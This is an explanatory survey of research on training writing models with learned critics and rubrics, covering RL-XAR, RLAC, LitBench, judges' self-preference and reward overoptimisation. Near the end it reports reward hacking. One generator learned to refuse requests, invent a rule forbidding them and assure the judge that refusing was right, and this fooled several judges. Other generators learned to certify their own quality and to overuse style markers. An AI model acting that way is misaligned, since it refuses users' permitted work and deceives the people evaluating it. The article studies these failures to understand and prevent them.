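Because the original prompt called for the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section should convey, the rubrics it produced were long lists of content. A model met most of the criteria by squeezing the whole paper into its conclusion, while an expert lost points for leaving the details to other sections.

The revised prompt gives 35% to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's purpose and 25% to 30% to choosing what matters for it. The rest goes to concision and to precise details that belong in the section. One minor detail from elsewhere in the paper caps the score for staying within the purpose at 5, and a list of results caps it at 2.

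As an invented example, suppose the four weights are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. An expert's conclusion draws two lessons from the work and gives no figures, and the judge scores it 8, 7, 7 and 6, for a weighted average of 7.25. A model's conclusion repeats the method and three results, and the judge scores it 2, 5, 5 and 5, for a weighted average of 3.80. Under the original rubric, the model's conclusion would probably have scored higher than the expert's because it covers more of the paper.

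Some of the new rules are stricter than normal practice. The revised prompt instructs the rubric writer to penalize abstracts that give exact numerical results rather than broad gains, yet the abstract of *Escaping the Verifier* gives three results to a tenth of a percentage point. The prompt also treats generic phrasing as a smaller fault than a specific detail in the wrong section. The optimizer had only eight papers to learn from, so some of its rules may reflect differences between those papers and Muse Spark's versions that don't matter to a reader.

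### The outer loop

Once the rubrics favour the experts' writing, ordinary reinforcement learning can begin. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, writes drafts, and the judge, Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters), scores them with the learned rubrics.

The trained generator may still have faults that the first rubrics missed, or may have picked up new ones. A second round of rubric learning therefore compares expert writing with the current generator's output, and training continues on all the rubrics collected so far. In principle, the process stops when the optimizer can no longer find a difference between the two.

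Li and colleagues note that RL-XAR resembles a generative adversarial network, but the reward works differently. An adversarial network rewards the generator when its output is mistaken for real data, so the generator can do no better than match that data. In RL-XAR, the reward depends on meeting criteria that experts usually meet better than the generator does, so a draft can outscore the expert's version.

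### Paper sections

For paper sections, the generator trained on 561 computer science papers, each with one of four sections missing at a time. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of rubric learning, using the first two sets of rubrics for training and the third for testing. In the tests, GPT-5.6 replaced the judge used in training. The scores below are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics (test only) |
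|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the generator scored higher than the human originals on the first rubrics, but its score on the third rubrics did not improve and its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the second rubrics target the faults the generator had after its first round. But the untrained model had those faults to a lesser degree, so training on one set of rubrics had introduced them or made them worse. The second round corrected these faults and raised the score on the third rubrics to 9.6.

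Li and colleagues rank each writer by the lowest of its three scores, which puts their model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus with 9.4. That lead comes entirely from the first set of rubrics, on which their model had trained. The two models tie on the third set. The second set also shows how narrow a learned rubric can be, since eight of the ten models compared scored higher on it than the human experts did.

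The third set is the fairest automatic test, although the same method produced it. On this set, a 27-billion-parameter model started clearly behind the strongest commercial models and ended level with the best of them.

The researchers also compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2, mainly because the untrained model kept summarising the whole paper and adding unnecessary numbers. That margin is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers had designed the method and knew what it was meant to fix, and they didn't compare the trained model's sections with the original ones or with Claude's.

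### Stories

In the story task, the generator reads about 2,500 words of a novel, ending mid-scene, and writes the next 300. The books come from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. For rubric learning, the researchers chose novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. They favoured less-read titles and dropped passages that a model could reproduce from memory.

The original rubrics scored novelists and Muse Spark almost equally on the validation passages, with a gap of +0.16. The gap later peaked at +2.77. After one round of training, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best commercial model, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8.

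This comparison favours the trained model, because the test kept the kind of rubric it had trained on and changed only the judge. On paper sections, a single round had raised the score on the training rubrics by nearly three points without raising it on the third set. The story experiment had no such separate set.

The human comparison is better evidence. Again without knowing which model had written which passage, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation 19 times and the untrained model's once. The untrained model often ignored the novelist's style and used weak similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth".

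When applying the learned story rubrics, the stronger judges all favoured the novelists, but Qwen3.5-27B itself scored Muse Spark's passages 0.55 points above the novelists' on average. Self-rewarding training would therefore have failed on this task even with good rubrics.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the generator and the rubric writer at the same time, using GRPO to reward each rubric for the gap it produced. This resembles EvoLM, except that the better text in each pair is the novelist's instead of the generator's latest. The generator scored 6.0 on the same test, up from 2.8 but below the main method's 8.2.

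### Wikipedia articles

The Wikipedia results were the weakest. The generator had to write a section given only the article's title and the section heading. The expert texts came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had reviewed and rated highly. Training raised the score from 2.7 to only 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6 and 8.2 for Claude 5.5 Opus. The researchers ran no human comparison.

Rubric learning had already gone less well, with the gap peaking at +1.07. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator or the training judge was too weak. The same rubrics produced a gap of +2.64 with GPT-5.6 as the judge but only +1.10 with the training judge, which fits the explanation that the training judge was too weak.

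The task may also be part of the problem, because a section on an obscure subject needs facts and the generator had no sources. A rubric or a better judge can't supply a date that the generator hasn't learned. The much larger commercial models have presumably learned more facts, which would explain why most of them scored far higher here even though the trained model beat them on stories.

### Quality or surface tells

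A critic that has to distinguish human text from a model's may rely on differences that have nothing to do with quality, such as punctuation or favourite words. Bou and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They answer that the process works as a curriculum, because once the generator has copied the superficial features, the critic can no longer use them to tell the two apart and has to find deeper ones.

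Their best evidence comes from arithmetic. One generator was rewarded only by a judge that had learned to recognise reference answers, and another by a program that checked its answers. The two learned to multiply four-digit numbers with about the same accuracy. A bare number has almost no style, so the judge must have learned something about correctness. In prose, a judge can rely on many more superficial features, and no similar test can show when it has stopped relying on them.

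RL-XAR has some protection because its rubrics are in plain language, so a developer can read them and reject a criterion about semicolons. Li and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics distinguish better human writing from worse. They sorted human papers into three groups by how well written they were and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. The best papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, the middle group 0.95 higher and the worst 0.37 higher.

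The order supports their case, but even badly written human papers outscored GPT-5.6, which suggests that the rubrics also measure something about authorship. The quality ratings also appear to come from Muse Spark, so this isn't a fully independent check.

Measurements of the stories show more directly what training changed. The last column adds a second reward, which a program calculates from the text's surface features.

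| Feature | Novelists | Before training | After RL-XAR | RL-XAR with the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The untrained model wrote shorter sentences than the novelists and used fewer semicolons. After training, it wrote longer sentences than they did and used more semicolons. The judge seems to have rewarded some marks of literary prose even when the model overdid them. Across 12 such features, training reduced the overall similarity between the model's passages and the novelists' from 0.68 to 0.61.

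The second reward corrects much of this. For each feature, a draft gets full credit if it falls within one standard deviation of the value in the novelist's own passage, and less the further away it is. The program averages the 12 results and multiplies the rubric score by that average. Similarity rose to 0.71 and the rubric score didn't change.

The judge gave the same score to writing whose sentences averaged 27 words and writing whose sentences averaged 20, though a reader would probably notice the difference. A developer can measure sentence length and correct it, but could miss habits that are harder to count, such as favouring a certain kind of ending.

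### When the expert's version is not better

RL-XAR labels the expert's version as better in every pair. This is probably right on average when the expert is a prize-winning novelist and the generator is a 27-billion-parameter model, but it won't hold for every passage. Even a good novel has dull pages, and a random 300-word excerpt may come from one. If the generator writes something livelier and the rubric scores it higher, that counts as an error, and the optimizer tries to revise the rubric to favour the dull page.

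Such errors do little harm while the experts are clearly better than the generator, because they are rare and share no consistent bias. They become more common as the generator improves. If it overtook the experts, most of the labels would be wrong, and rubric learning would begin to penalize whatever made the generator's writing better. Stopping when the gap closes guards against this, but it also means the method can't distinguish a generator that has matched the experts from one that has surpassed them.

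Li and colleagues believe that standard reinforcement learning could produce superhuman writing if the reward were good enough. Their rubrics might let a generator somewhat surpass the experts, for instance by being more concise. But the rubrics can reward only qualities that already distinguish experts from models, so they couldn't reward a virtue that the experts lack.

The choice of expert texts also affects what the critic learns. The novels and Wikipedia articles were chosen using literary prizes and Wikipedia's reviews, which are human judgements made for other purposes. For papers, Muse Spark rated the writing in 400 candidates, and the researchers kept the top 13 for rubric learning and testing. The expert papers therefore reflect a model's taste, even though they were supposed to correct it. The prize-winning novels are old enough to be out of copyright, so a generator trained toward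 them may learn the habits of an earlier period along with the skill.

### A critic that must prove its objection

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a generator and critic against each other, but takes its labels from an outside check instead of expert text. The critic reads a draft and names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it. A separate validator then checks the claim. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped.

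A text meets all of its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a critic that can find that requirement makes it unnecessary to check the others. The generator is trained to maximise the average of R(s, a, c), and the critic to minimise it. R is 1 if text a, written for prompt s, passes check c, and 0 if it fails. The generator writes several texts for each prompt, and DPO trains it toward those that passed the critic's check. DPO also trains the critic toward objections that the validator confirmed.

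In one of the two main tests, the task was to write short biographies, and a validator checked the claims against Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A generator trained with a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

Wu and colleagues ran two further experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B. In the first, they froze the critic, and 82.5% of the generator's facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the generator achieved this by stating fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while the generator trained with the learning critic averaged 21.6. In the second experiment, they replaced the validator's answers with random ones, and accuracy fell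 slightly below its starting level, so a critic that keeps learning is useful only if something reliable checks its claims.

RLAC doesn't assume that the expert is always right. A critic gains nothing by objecting to harmless phrasing if the validator rejects the objection. RLAC's second main experiment was on programming, where tests can expose a fault. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories but haven't tried it there.

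A validator could check some criticisms of a story against the text. If a lighthouse keeper's brother drowns in the first paragraph of a ghost story and knocks at the door in the fifth, a critic could point to both sentences, and a validator could confirm that the story never explains the contradiction. But if the critic objects that the last line is trite, only another judge of prose could validate the objection.

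## How far critics agree with human readers

No validator can determine whether a story's last line is trite, so training on such questions depends on how well the critic predicts what readers think. Researchers can measure this before training by giving the critic pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the one they preferred.

### Votes on Reddit stories

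*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and other users vote on them. The team dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Filtering mattered more than the number of pairs, as small reward models trained on several hundred thousand or a million loosely filtered pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy on the test. Without the length filter, they mostly scored the longer story higher.

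The best of ten untrained judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models reached 70% to 71%, and small open models reached 58% to 66%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do better. A Bradley-Terry reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on the LitBench pairs reached 78%, as did a judge trained to answer "A" or "B".

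Training that judge to reason before giving a verdict, by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, lowered its accuracy to 72%. Reasoning had helped the judge in *Rewarding Creativity*, but that judge had far fewer labels and was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Imitated explanations may add noise when labels are plentiful.

A vote on this forum means that someone enjoyed a story of about 550 words. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, while many losers were dry or hard to follow. A statistical analysis linked winning to dark humour and characters' inner thoughts, and losing to long passages of world-building. The researchers acknowledge that votes also depend on the time of posting, the author's reputation and social dynamics on the forum.

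Fein and colleagues then tested the reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, 10 to 13 of 46 crowd workers compared the stories the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the reward model works on model-written stories, but the highest- and lowest-ranked stories should be the easiest to tell apart. A critic in a training loop scores model-written drafts, so 56% may be a better guide to its usefulness than the earlier 78%.

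### Edits by professional writers

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers edited to remove clichés, overwrought prose and needless explanation. Each edited paragraph is labelled as better than its original, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained several reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. The best, called WQRM, is a small model that learned both to choose between two paragraphs and to predict their scores.

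They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five existing collections. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge picked the preferred text in four of them. The average also includes the fifth, a set of longer stories. The last row comes from Fein and colleagues, who ran their own reward model on the same collections.

| Judge | Human text or model text | Model draft or edited version | Prize-winning author or student imitator | Crowd votes on chatbot answers | Average of five |
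|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| OpenAI o3, untrained | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| LitBench reward model | 50.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 |

In the first collection, experts preferred the human text, while GPT-4o chose the model's version more than nine times out of ten. WQRM made almost no mistakes there, but neither did Pangram, a program that only estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Excluding this collection, WQRM's average falls to 67.9, while o3's falls only to 63.5, so much of WQRM's lead comes from recognising machine prose. When people wrote both texts, o3 and the LitBench model did as well as WQRM.

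WQRM was trained on professionals' judgments and performs at chance on crowd votes. The LitBench model was trained on Reddit users' judgments and performs close to chance except on pairs of texts by two human authors. Each model seems to have learned its labelers' taste in the kind of text they read. A general reward model from the company Skywork scores 93% on a standard test of reward models but scored only 60.5% on this test.

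### The experts' check

Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked nine professional writers to judge WQRM's choices. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 first drafts, and fine-tuned copies of these models produced 20 edits of each draft. The writers ranked each first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit WQRM scored highest, without a reference text. WQRM's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The random edit ranked only slightly better than the draft, which suggests that WQRM's selection improved the rankings more than the editing did.

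Overall, the writers agreed with WQRM's ordering of two texts 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. Many of the drafts in a GRPO group will be close in quality, and even WQRM predicts a reader's preference between such drafts only slightly better than chance.

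The comparison with prize-winning authors is weaker evidence because no reader took part. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained WQRM with 100 paragraphs by five such authors, each labelled 10, and 80 magazine paragraphs by creative-writing students, each labelled 7.5. The retrained model scored passages by prize-winning authors and language models' attempts at the same content. In the short-prompt comparison, the authors' median score was 8.9 and the models' medians ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed prompts, the best models reached about 7.0, while students writing from the same details scored 8.6.

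The retrained model had learned to give this kind of author a 10, and the five authors in its training data were among those tested. It could also have produced much of the gap by recognising machine-written prose. The result fits the researchers' view that models of early 2025 wrote worse than trained writers, but can't establish that they did.

### How far readers agree with one another

A critic can't agree with every reader if readers disagree. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors, each with at least 15 years of experience, read news articles and short answers to questions. After practising together and discussing the guidelines, the editors said whether each text was "slop", a popular word for poor machine-written prose, and then marked the passages that bothered them.

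The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. A measure that allows for this ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 overall and from 0.12 to 0.42 on news alone.

The editors agreed much more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the text one editor marked overlapped with what another had marked. These figures are raised by the measure, which counts it as full agreement when neither editor marked a stretch of text. The editors seem to have noticed similar faults but weighed them differently. Thin content, irrelevance, errors and bias all predicted one editor's verdict, while only wordiness clearly predicted another's.

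GPT-5, given the same guide, called 8% of the texts slop, and its kappa with the editors was 0.01. The editors agreed with one another about as poorly, so the low kappa is only weak evidence that GPT-5 is a bad judge. Its highlighting is a clearer failure, since at most 16% of the text it highlighted matched theirs. That result is more worrying for a critic that writes advice, because it has to find the faulty sentence.

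Disagreement among readers limits a critic's measured accuracy. Suppose each reader independently chooses the majority's preferred text 80% of the time. Two readers then agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A perfect critic, one that always picked the majority's choice, would match a single reader only 80% of the time. A critic that matched single readers 66% of the time would pick the majority's choice about 77% of the time. Agreement between real readers can be about as low as the 68% in this example. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers judged 400 pairs of answers to general requests and gave the same verdict on 66.5% of the pairs, with ties allowed.

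Readers agree more when the gap in quality is large. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, but they ranked the models differently. Many tests of judges therefore keep only the clearer cases. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) takes its creative-writing pairs from a collection that kept a pair only if at least two of three professional evaluators agreed and the two texts' scores differed by at least a point on a scale from 0 to 3. High accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence that a judge can rank drafts of similar quality.

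The newest results on stories vary widely. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model and human scores for stories written by people, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two judges put the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise, and above chance but weak for seven other qualities. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89.9% of ratings in a sample of 100, and people agreed with one another on 91.6%. The two results may differ less than they appear to, because an agreement rate can be high when most texts get the same mark, which isn't true of a rank correlation. The qualities being judged also differ. A critic that is reliable on one part of a rubric may be useless on another, and the surprise result suggests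 that critics may be poorly suited to rewarding originality.

### Why models favour their own text

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a language model that compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with its own version and preferred its own, praising its emotional depth. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this self-preference using summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

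Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own text because they recognised it. GPT-4 could already pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same trend, which makes the training itself a less likely cause. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

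Later work found that measured self-preference can include ordinary mistakes. A judge that can't answer a question well may also be unable to tell which answer is better, so it will sometimes choose its own bad answer by accident. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If a judge gives its own bad answer a 40% chance of being better and the other model's bad answer 37%, only three percentage points are self-preference.

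Across four earlier experiments, this comparison removed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. On the news summaries, it reversed the effect, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some larger models kept a real bias. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, still favoured its own inferior answers to general requests by 12 points.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the selections. No self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But labelling a selection "your own" raised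 its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, compared with attributing it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. A training program can avoid this labelling effect by not telling the critic who wrote the draft.

The judges in that experiment saw no prose, so they had no familiar style to respond to. Familiarity is the other main explanation, and Awuni and colleagues tested it with four families of open models. No judge scored its own text, but each scored text by a smaller or larger model from its family. To avoid confusing bias with quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. For example, Qwen's answers earned 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

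The judges also assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability, on average. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, but the association fits the idea that a judge scores text higher when it could have written that text itself.

In GRPO, all the drafts in a group come from one generator, so a flat bonus for belonging to the critic's model family cancels out. A preference for predictable text still affects the drafts' relative scores, because some are more predictable than others.

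### Whether another family's judge removes the bias

Using a judge from another model family should remove any bonus that judges give their own family, but recent estimates of that bonus disagree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. Removing the written criteria didn't fix this, and seven of the eight judges still favoured their own work. On feedback about stories, however, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only small family preferences, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds none after controlling for real differences between the generators.

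Model judges can be biased toward their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. On a test of checkable instructions, self-preference was strongest when judges compared two texts directly and weaker when they gave scores or applied a rubric. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

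A panel of critics can't correct a preference that all its members share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models from four companies chose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, a model's preference for its own writing added only 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain. The data would probably have revealed an effect of five points.

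The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. But the tests for RL-XAR gave a similar result with much newer models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both preferred model-written paper sections to the experts' originals, whichever of the two models had written them. A preference for model prose is a mistake when the readers who matter prefer the human text, but it isn't always one, as the readers of the Korean essays show.

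Agreement between judges from different companies can rule out one model's quirks, as when Kim and colleagues checked their judge against Claude, but it can't show that the judges' ratings match readers' preferences. Showing that requires labels from people, preferably the intended readers. Without these labels, a generator can learn to produce writing that every available judge overrates.

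## How training widens a critic's errors

A critic that agrees with readers 70% of the time may not be accurate enough for training, because training moves the generator toward the drafts with the highest scores. A draft can score highly because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and each update makes both kinds more common.

### A worked example

Suppose a critic's score is a draft's true quality plus a bonus for a house style, such as balanced sentences and an ending that states a lesson. Quality and style vary independently from draft to draft, each with a standard deviation of 1. The generator writes 16 drafts, and training moves it toward the one with the highest score.

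The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the winning draft scores 2.50 above average. Quality and style contribute equally to the differences in score, so the winner is about 1.25 above average in each. The biased critic still raises quality, but by less than the 1.77 that a critic with no bonus for style would have achieved.

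As training continues, the generator stops making its worst mistakes, and its drafts become more alike in quality. If σ is the standard deviation of quality and that of style stays at 1, the same selection raises quality by

1.77 × σ² / √(σ² + 1)

When σ is 0.3, quality rises by only 0.15, while style rises by 1.69. The drafts hardly differ in quality, so the critic's bonus now determines the winner of nearly every contest, even though it is no larger than before.

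If readers don't mind the house style, this only wastes effort. Suppose instead each point of style lowers their enjoyment by a tenth of a point.

| Spread of quality (σ) | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in style | Change for readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | +1.12 |
| 0.6 | 2.06 | 0.55 | 1.51 | +0.39 |
| 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.15 | 1.69 | −0.02 |

The score rises in every row, but in the last row the selected draft is slightly worse for readers than an average draft. GRPO adjusts probabilities instead of selecting a single draft, so the example shows the direction of the change but not its speed.

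### Retraining the critic on its own choices

Now suppose the developer trains a new critic to tell the winning drafts from the losing ones. At best, the new critic learns the old critic's rule, including its bonus, because the old critic used that rule to pick the winners.

The new critic will probably do worse, since style is easier to recognise than quality. Suppose its estimate of quality has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. While σ, the standard deviation of quality, is 1, the new critic should give quality 92% of its old weight. Once σ has fallen to 0.3, the error is as large as the differences in quality, and the best fit to the old choices gives quality 50% of its old weight, while style keeps its full weight. The next selection raises quality by 0.08 and style by 1.73, so the bias has grown relative to quality, although nobody introduced a new error.

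Labels from readers would have the opposite effect. If readers choose by quality alone, the texts they prefer have no more of the house style than the ones they reject, so the new critic learns to ignore that style.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this pattern carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained a generator against each smaller model. As training went on, the gold-standard score of the generator's outputs rose, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

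They describe the curve in terms of the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one. For picking the best of n drafts, and for reinforcement learning, the gold-standard gains are

R = d(α − βd) and R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the critic's errors erode it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues fitted that curve to selections from up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger generator started from a higher score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

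The paper also analyses a critic whose score is quality plus independent noise, much like the worked example without the harm to readers. In that model, quality never falls as the score rises, so noise alone can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to texts unlike those the critic was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the critic may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

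A newer analysis adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is now the spread of true reward among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the critic, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

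### When the gold standard fails too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test judges that reason before scoring. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120B, which Kim and colleagues had used as their judge. This gold standard scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to match its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO to predict its scores. The researchers used the judges to train three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests, for up to 1,200 steps.

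Most generators eventually scored close to the maximum with their own judge. With non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose and then fell steeply, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

Liu and colleagues found that a generator trained with a reasoning judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to decline the request, invent a rule that forbade it and assure the judge that declining was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold standard gave these outputs high scores, so the reasoning judges had succeeded by the experiment's measure. The scores stayed high even after the researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions to warn against the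 pattern.

The outputs also fooled a judge that played no part in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The 8B generator scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing requests, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the difficult technical requests. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing requests and 86.2% on the technical ones, again with outputs designed to mislead the judge. The generators based on Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

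The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict which judge's generators would fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4B judge trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning scored 85.9, and one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 85.1. Yet generators trained with the first judge fooled the gold standard, while those trained with the second fooled only their own judge. This is probably because a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its errors, so the same writing fools both. Gold-standard experiments can show where a critic differs from the model that taught it, but not the errors they share.

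### Satisfying the rubric

Liu and colleagues found that a generator still learned to exploit a 14B non-reasoning judge when the judge was given a written rubric for each request. A rubric seems harder to exploit than a bare score because it says what the text has to do, and these rubrics, written by the gold-standard judge, did raise the 14B judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7.

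A generator can meet a rubric's wording but not its intent. It can also exploit the judge's biases in applying the criteria, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a rubric judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias term. Its examples of bias are long-windedness, flattery and "self-certification", which means including statements in a text that the text is good. The outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120B are examples of self-certification, as are the explanations that Writing-Zero's rival generator attached to its work.

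One criterion in the earlier lighthouse rubric requires a last line that makes the reader want the next one. A generator could learn to end every opening with a knock at the door. A judge that reads one opening at a time could pass them all, even though a person reading several in a row would be bored by the fourth.

### Drafts that grow alike

A common criticism of this training is that outputs lose variety, which researchers call mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary monitoring misses the problem because each output scores well by itself and the reward goes up. The loss of variety appears only when someone compares many outputs, which most training programs don't do.

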